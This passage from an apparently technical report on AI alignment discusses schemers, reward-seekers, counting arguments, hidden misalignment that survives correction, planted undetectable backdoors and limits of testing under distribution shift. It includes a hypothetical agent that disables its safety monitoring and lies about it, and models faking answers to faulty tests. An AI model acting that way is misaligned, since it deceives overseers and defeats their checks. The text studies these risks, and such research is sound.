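A reward model is a second model that grades answers. A motive has "influence in deployment" if it still shapes the model's actions when people use the model. A motive becomes stronger in training to the extent that the actions it favours strengthen it. Training can therefore favour a motive aimed at any point on the graph, if pursuing that point also leads to high reward.

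Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that can earn the highest possible reward. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it such as being deployed. Schemers want a long-term effect, such as power, and behave well in training because that helps them reach deployment. The third kind is a combination of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the grader in another, which together earn full reward.

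The motive developers intend is often not on this list. If one test in 50 is wrong, a model that always writes correct code passes 98% of them, while a fitness-seeker, a capable schemer or a suitable patchwork can pass them all. Training then rewards the intended motive less than the others. If every test were right, the intended motive would tie with them.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek power in deployment, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. They think fitness-seekers would probably keep doing whatever training would reward, which makes them easier to control, though not safe. A patchwork's behaviour depends on the motives it combines. A fine enough patchwork can describe any behaviour, because it can include a separate motive for every action. Such a patchwork is the same as the "exactly what it did" description in the table, and it can't be used to predict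 what a model will do in new situations.

Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors (inductive bias, in this report's terms) to judge which kind is likely. Some of these priors favour schemers or fitness-seekers, because a single general goal may take fewer weights to represent than many special ones. A prior for speed favours a patchwork, because acting on habits is quicker than reasoning from a distant goal. Pretraining may favour the intended motive if the data contains a lot about it. The priors matter more because training rarely reaches the highest possible reward. Many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so training never reinforces those cheats.

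*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives another reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs a way to notice when good behaviour no longer serves its goal. If that never happens in training, the mechanism for noticing it goes unused and might deteriorate. But plain gradient descent leaves unused mechanisms unchanged, so something else, such as weight decay, would have to cause the deterioration.

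Training can change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. A model that loses reward for refusing to fake an answer to a faulty test may come to want to fake answers, or it may come to believe that its developers want it to. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest distinguishing these cases by convincing the model that its developers don't want faked answers. If the model was faking answers because of a false belief, it should then stop.

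They acknowledge that the model treats selection as if its order didn't matter, although an early penalty might stop an AI from ever trying a certain cheat again. They also acknowledge that it leaves out most of what could happen when an AI reflects on its own goals. The model is most useful as a list of motives that a good score cannot rule out.

### Counting the ways to be a schemer

The best-known argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possible models. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a model that does well because it wants reward needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because all such goals give it the same reason to do well in training. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that get high reward. In its strict form, the argument concludes that training will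 probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict form, because training may favour one kind of model over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where Bob ate if he may prefer Mexican food. Even a huge imbalance might be easy to overcome. If there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, and each training step can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would offset the imbalance, and large training runs have far more.

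He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy version, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He estimated about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it was somewhat better than human, pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation, and was trained by the standard methods of the time on long and varied tasks.

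Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million problems in adding four-digit numbers. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so almost all such functions are useless on new problems, yet the network learned to add. Bad solutions also exist close to the ones that training finds. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

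Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this by asking how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer depends on what "random" means. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

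Evan Hubinger and others replied to Belrose and Pope's essay that one should count settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple function leaves more of the weights free, so more settings produce it, just as more RNA sequences fold into a shape with few requirements. This count predicts that networks will generalise and agrees with the experiments on random weights by Valle Pérez and colleagues.

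With this reply, the counting argument can still work in principle, but it now has to show that schemers take up more of the space of weights than other models with equal reward, and nobody has measured that. But Carlsmith roughly estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of a large model's weights, whereas reasoning from a distant goal to good behaviour might use 0.1% of its computation. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, which would count against scheming.

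Belrose and Pope overreach too when they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1%. Neural networks do well on new data, which shows that training favours some functions over others. But a schemer would also do well on new data from the training distribution, so this is not evidence against schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope's other reasons include a claim about inductive bias, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Experiments could test this claim.

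One reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of the possibilities however one counts them. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Similarly, the two-feature model has infinitely many perfect solutions that rely mainly on the grass, but gradient descent from zero weights never reaches any of them. Counting can show that the training signal leaves a motive open, but not which motive the rest of the training process will produce.

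If a schemer did arise, the training signal would leave its goal unconstrained. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with noticing that a model that does well in training for the sake of paperclips would score the same if its goal changed to staples. Its goal might then drift, as the share of unconditional cooperators can in a population playing tit-for-tat. This would undermine one reason for scheming, because good behaviour would no longer protect the goal that motivated it.

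### Does correction leave only hidden misalignment?

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models have bad motives, and the developer's tests detect 5 of them. Rejecting those 5 leaves 95 models, of which 5 are bad, so the risk falls from 10% to about 5%. But the tests can't detect any of the bad models that remain.

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) describes hypothetical agents whose long-term memories gradually alter their values. Developers correct the changes they can see, but agents with hidden bad motives escape correction and build up over time, even if the tests are good.

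How quickly bad agents accumulate depends on how often good agents go wrong. Suppose 1% of good agents go wrong in each round, and developers immediately correct 95% of these but never detect the other 5%. The population then loses one good agent in 2,000 per round, and half of its agents are bad after about 1,400 rounds. If only 0.1% go wrong per round, this takes about 14,000 rounds, which leaves more time to improve the tests.

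The calculation also assumes that hidden bad agents never change back. If one in 200 of them became good again each round, their share would never rise above about 9%. Clymer and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Staying aligned takes a special arrangement of the weights, but so does being misaligned in a way that no test detects, so it isn't obvious why random change should lead from one to the other.

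Clymer and colleagues base their answer on the counting argument, and they list three claims that would have to be true. Hidden misalignment must take up much more of the space of weights than alignment does. A path of consistently low loss must connect the two regions. Long training must also tend to end in the larger region, wherever it starts. They knew of no tests of these claims.

Work on other behaviours gives some evidence. Pan found a path of the second kind in an image classifier: the classifier lost most of its robustness along a line where the training objective hardly changed. The claim about long training is more doubtful, because plain gradient descent can stay influenced by its starting point indefinitely. Purely random change would also be slow, as Springer and colleagues calculated for the erosion of safety training. Correlated responses are faster, but their direction depends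 on the training data, so they needn't lead towards hidden misalignment.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents that went wrong at different rates and could not change back. Detection removed many of the unstable agents, and their replacements resembled the survivors, so the population became more stable. The share of good agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 to 1,000 rounds lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. It fell much further when few of the original agents were stable.

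In a second simulation, gradient descent adjusted four numbers that represented a model's ability, its alignment and the quality of a detector. Each correction slightly improved alignment but also made the detector slightly less reliable, so alignment eventually collapsed. Alignment did not collapse when Clymer and colleagues assumed that weakening the detector also harmed the model's ability. It is an open question whether real detectors have this property, but a developer could look for ones that do.

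Clymer and colleagues' experiment with real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions and then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to protect itself. Its answers hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini got worse and then better again, which doesn't fit steady drift. Cao and colleagues found that similar instruction data often weakened refusals, but weaker refusals are a visible fault, and a model that refuses less has not necessarily acquired a new goal. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the drift they hypothesised probably either doesn't happen or is too slow to matter, though their hypothesis might describe more capable systems better.

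Hidden motives could also build up without drift. Redwood Research points out that developers who find a reward-seeking model and train against the warning signs may end up with a model whose bad motives are harder to notice. This training pushes in a consistent direction, so it could act much faster than random change. The remedy is to keep some tests out of training. A developer who does this may keep finding problems, and then has to choose between fixing the cause, using a model with known faults, and falling behind competitors.

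Tests before release also can't detect motives that a model acquires after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile in the near future.

### What a single incident can show

Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to switch off its safety monitoring, then falsely denies switching it off. This would be enough to conclude that the agent is unsafe in that situation, but not to identify its motive.

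An agent might remove monitoring because it was in the way of finishing a task, because the agent wanted less oversight, or because it misunderstood what it had permission to do. A false denial afterwards makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but an agent that had learned to make its work look successful might also deny a mistake. More incidents of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right. Repeating the task with monitoring that doesn't get in the way would help, since an agent that is merely too determined to finish should then leave the monitoring alone.

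A model's written reasoning may reveal more about its motives than its conduct does. If a model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models, that would be evidence for one step in the argument about schemers, because a model can behave well in order to protect its goals only if it thinks about what training does to them.

Discovering that a model thinks about its own training would not show that its goals are bad, or that its reasoning succeeded in protecting any goals. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes but does so in some situations for the sake of animal welfare and in others for the sake of long-term harmlessness. They also note that a model that shares its developers' long-term goals could do well in training for the same reason as a schemer. Neither good scores nor the discovery that a model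 thinks about its training would distinguish the two. One would also have to know which goals the model was trying to protect, and its written reasoning is direct evidence of that only if it reflects how the model actually decides.

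## What can be guaranteed outside the training distribution

A developer can measure how often a model misbehaves without knowing what goals it has learned. If the model passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A model that failed on 0.1% of inputs would pass all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

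Drug regulators use the same rule. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, as many as one patient in 1,000 may still get it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, if a grader finds no failures in a language model's answers to 3,000 test prompts but notices only half of failures, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 prompts are in Welsh, the limit for Welsh is about 5%.

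The limit is no longer valid if the developer used the same tests to choose the model. If 20 candidate models each fail on 0.1% of inputs, and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A developer who keeps repairing a model until it passes has the same problem and needs fresh tests.

### When the inputs change

The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive with the same frequencies in use as in testing. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a simple way to relax this. If no input is more than k times as frequent in use as it was in testing, then

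failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in testing.

With k = 50, a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate becomes 5%, because in the worst case every failure falls on inputs that have become 50 times as common. If some inputs could never have occurred in testing, k is infinite and there is no limit.

A developer who can keep unfamiliar inputs rare can still guarantee a maximum failure rate. If 2% of the inputs in use could never have appeared in testing, and the rest are at most 50 times as frequent as in testing, the failure rate is at most 5% + 2% = 7%.

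In practice, k is hard to establish because it has to hold for every individual input, not just broad categories. If the share of medical questions doubles, k is 2 only if the new questions are otherwise like the old ones. Ben-David adds that estimating these ratios may require unrealistically large samples. Multiplying by k also makes the limit useless for a model that often fails. If a model fails on 2% of inputs in testing and k is 50, the limit on its failure rate in use is 100%.

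### Two rules that fit the same data

Better learning methods can't remove this problem without further assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has labelled examples from one distribution but is judged on another, from which it has only unlabelled inputs.

Their proof uses two rules that agree on every training input and give opposite yes-or-no answers on the new ones. The learner gets the same data whichever rule is correct, so it cannot tell which one is. Any answer it gives on a new input is wrong under one of the rules. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. The same argument applies to the two-feature model when the candidate rules are "return x1" and "return x2".

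Ben-David and colleagues used this argument to examine three common assumptions. The first, covariate shift, is that each input has the same correct answer in both distributions. The second is that the two distributions are similar, in the sense that classifiers of the chosen kind can hardly tell them apart. The third is that a single classifier of that kind does well on both. Similarity and a good shared classifier are together enough for a guarantee, and adding covariate shift contributes nothing. Covariate shift combined with only one of the others is not enough.

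A classifier that is right about its training inputs can fail on similar new inputs, even if no input's correct answer changes. For example, suppose many evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always "no", and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". Each available classifier answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The two sets are almost indistinguishable to such a classifier because their points alternate, and each point's correct answer stays the same. But a threshold that is right about all the odd points is wrong about nearly all the even ones.

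A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, which can help or do harm. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. If the model must answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it, the best threshold is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9. Now suppose all the new inputs lie above 0.9. If the correct answer there is still "yes", ordinary training gets every one wrong and reweighting gets them all right. If it is now "no", the results are reversed. Nothing in the learner's data shows which case applies.

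When similarity and a good shared classifier are both available, the guarantee is

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + distance between the distributions + combined error of the best shared classifier.

For example, if the three terms are 1%, 5% and 2%, the limit is 8%. The developer can estimate the first two without knowing any correct answers for the new inputs, but not the third. The guarantee therefore depends partly on an assumption that the developer could check only with labelled examples from the new setting.

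Ben-David describes another approach, which assumes that nearby inputs usually have the same answer. If k is also finite, copying the answer of the nearest training example works. But halving the part of the error that depends on the amount of data takes 2^(d+1) times as many examples, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is 2,048 times as many examples, and photographs have thousands of dimensions.

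Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that a learner can need a very large amount of data even under strong assumptions. In one of their cases, no input is more than twice as frequent in the new distribution as in the training distribution, and the learner knows that the correct rule belongs to a very simple family. With a trillion possible inputs, it can still need about 775,000 examples to get an error below 10% with 90% reliability. The number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

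These are worst cases. Miller and colleagues found, across more than 3,000 models, that accuracy often carries over to new data in a predictable way. But a pattern found in past distribution shifts is evidence about the next shift only if that shift is similar.

### Refusing to answer

A guarantee can hold under weaker conditions if the model is allowed to refuse to classify some inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that refuses to classify any input on which equally good classifiers disagree.

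The procedure first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible, and it refuses to answer wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search among the inputs it still answers until no such classifier disagrees with the original on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. The correct rule is one of the candidates, because it fits the training data. If the original classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, not counting those already refused, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue. In the two-feature model, the procedure would refuse to answer on inputs such as (1, 0) if enough of them appeared among the new inputs.

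The guarantee covers errors on the new inputs and refusals on inputs like the old ones. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new inputs, errors stay below 2ε and refusals below ε with probability 1 − δ, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, errors on the new inputs are at most 6.8% and refusals on familiar inputs at most 3.4%, with 95% probability. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes this as the first such guarantee for every family of limited VC dimension. The guarantee is very weak for large neural networks. If d were a billion, reducing ε to 10% would take about 25 trillion labelled examples.

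The drawback is that the model may refuse an unknown number of the new inputs. The only general limit on its refusal rate there is its refusal rate on familiar inputs plus the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 30%, the model in the example may refuse up to 33.4% of the time, and if the distributions don't overlap, it may refuse everything. Frequent refusal is sometimes right. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 should perhaps refuse many scans from patients with COVID-19.

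The algorithm also needs to receive the new inputs in batches, because a single input may look normal when a thousand copies of it would not. To demonstrate this, Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified example of each of eight handwritten letters and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each example to the test data. An existing method that handles one input at a time had an error rate of 77%. A simplified version of their own algorithm, which learned to tell training inputs from new ones, kept both errors and needless refusals low.

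All of this assumes that some classifier in the family is always right. If the best one is wrong 2% of the time on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors on the new inputs and refusals on familiar ones will both stay below 5%. Refusal also has to be safe. If a classifier refuses to judge a loan application, the bank can pass it to a member of staff, but an agent that stops halfway through changing the bank's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

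### Behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose

Testing is least reliable when the trainer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that the company could build in a backdoor that would let any application be approved after a slight change. The classifier would pass the bank's accuracy tests, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could find the backdoor. For some simple kinds of network, this is true even if the bank can examine all the weights and the training data.

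Therefore, no efficient method of inspection can work on every possible model. One might still work on every honestly trained model, because the proof depends on a trainer who deliberately uses a secret key to make a behaviour resist inspection. A behaviour that arises by accident could still be too rare for anyone to find, but the theorem is no reason to think so.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the result doesn't extend to behaviour that a model learns only from the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model when to misbehave, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the condition. An attacker therefore can't teach a condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Accidental behaviour usually comes from data too, so it is closer to this case. But Kaneko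 assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know the behaviour exists has none.

### Ways to leave less open

A developer can also try to reduce the freedom that training leaves. Weight changes that never alter the output need no remedy, although they make networks harder to compare. The table shows how six methods deal with the other three cases: conditionally neutral changes, links between tested and untested behaviour, and tests that are too weak or rare.

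| Method | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Broader training data | Conditionally neutral changes, weak or rare tests and misleading ties |
| Stress tests on several training runs | Conditionally neutral changes, and misleading ties that all runs share |
| Disagreement between models | Conditionally neutral changes |
| Describing stronger evaluators in training | Conditionally neutral changes, by creating a useful tie |
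| Inspecting internal structure | Conditionally neutral changes and ties |
| Formal verification | Conditionally neutral changes and rare inputs, within a stated range |

Broader training data is the most direct method, because it turns untested inputs into tested ones. Adding the same inputs to the tests also makes k finite. If a kind of request makes up 5% of use, including it as 0.1% of the test data lowers k for those requests from infinity to 50, as long as the examples are typical. A small share can be enough in training too. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues (2026), changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples overrode a strong earlier tendency. However, developers can add only the cases they think of, and extra data can worsen performance on other inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that training on misleading pictures made models worse on ordinary ones.

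Stress tests on several training runs show whether a good result comes from the training recipe or from luck. If ten runs all pass, up to 26% of future runs could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, which nobody could afford for a leading language model. The 2026 study of models pretrained twice on the same data found that a new run has different weaknesses, so tests on other runs can't replace tests on the model the developer will release.

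Disagreement between models can be measured without knowing the correct answers. When two models disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, so their average error rate was at least 25.5%. The actual rate was about 74%, far above this minimum, because the models often made the same mistake or were both wrong in different ways. Although disagreement is a useful warning of errors, a low rate of it is therefore only weak evidence that the models are safe.

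Disagreement between models is a better warning if the models are trained to differ. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of four pictures, any one of which was enough to determine the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing when only another picture was informative. Reruns that all rely on the digit would agree, so they would give no warning. Among eight models trained to differ, the best accuracy was 91% using the house number, 81% using the clothing and 67% using the vehicle.

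They also retrained only the last layer of a network for detecting cancer in tissue images. Ordinary retraining gave about 68% accuracy at a new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of twelve deliberately different versions averaged about 82%. Identifying the best version requires labelled images from the new hospital, but accuracy on fewer than 1,000 of them predicted overall accuracy there almost perfectly. A little data from the new setting can therefore show which version to choose when no amount of the original data would. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly found workable solutions that ordinary reruns had missed.

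A newer idea is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. When the model is deployed, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model behaves as if that evaluator were judging it.

Harris and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a user's answers to simple addition problems. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing out the mistake and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, and a label showed how easily the evaluator could be misled. They then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be misled. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. But the model failed to learn the pattern with three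 of the nine seeds. The extrapolation was also modest, since pointing out mistakes had already earned more reward in training whenever the reward for agreeing was below 1.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 49.4% when trained with shuffled labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the method recovered only part of the even-handedness lost in the biased training. It is best understood as a way of steering inductive bias, not as a guarantee about a particular model.

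Inspecting a model's internals could in principle reveal an untested behaviour before an input triggers it. In the two-feature model, anyone who reads the weights knows the output on (1, 0) without testing it. Large networks are much harder to read. Findings from inspection must also be checked against behaviour, since Cao and colleagues (2026) could still read harmfulness from models that had begun to comply. These findings can also go out of date, as Wilam's list of neurons (2026) did.

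Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range. A two-feature model that fits the training distribution perfectly returns x2 + w1(x1 − x2), so if the features never differ by more than 0.1, its output is always within 0.1 × |w1| of x2. This bound is 0.05 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and 0.3 for (−3, 4), although no test on the training distribution could tell the two models apart.

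Such a proof could also have exposed the failure Pan described in 2026, where a classifier had lost its resistance to a strong attack but still seemed robust under a weaker one. A proof covers every alteration up to a given size, including those that no known attack would find. But the computation needed can grow very quickly, because each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and 50 neurons that could be in either state give about 10^15 combinations. The property also has to be expressible in mathematics. This is possible for "the label doesn't change if no pixel changes by more than 1%", but nobody has a formula for "the assistant never deceives its user".

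### Whether testing is enough without understanding

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that aligning AI requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They compare AI with the steam engine, which engineers developed largely by trial and error. As engines ran at higher temperatures and pressures, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. Advanced AI could likewise push the world into conditions far from its training data.

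They also describe opposing views. Some argue that machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind, and that the practical methods that turned language models into assistants may keep working. Others doubt that anyone can understand large networks well enough, and would work on safeguards and policy instead.

Medicine gives the practical view some support. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, relying on trials followed by years of monitoring. Monitoring can find far rarer problems than testing can. If people use a model a million times a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses will occur about once a day, while 3,000 tests would have had a 0.3% chance of finding it. Monitoring also covers the inputs people actually send, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

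Monitoring helps only if someone notices the failure while the damage can still be repaired. For example, resetting an image classifier to its averaged weights could rescue it only soon after its collapse. Copies of a model also share their weights, so a new situation that makes one fail may make all of them fail on the same day. A rate of one failure in a million uses is then misleading, because the failures may all come at once.

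The impossibility results support Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' claim that good results on familiar inputs can't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But they don't show that the missing information has to come from a model's internal structure. Labelled examples from the new setting, limits on what the model may be asked to do, or a proof of some narrow property can supply it. Broad testing, monitoring and correction can be enough for a model whose mistakes are visible and reversible.

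The argument for understanding a system is much stronger when it will act in situations nobody can sample beforehand and a single failure could be irreversible. Examples from those situations don't exist yet, monitoring would catch a failure too late, and a proof of a narrow property covers too little. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. If so, the only safe choice would be not to give a system that much freedom to act.
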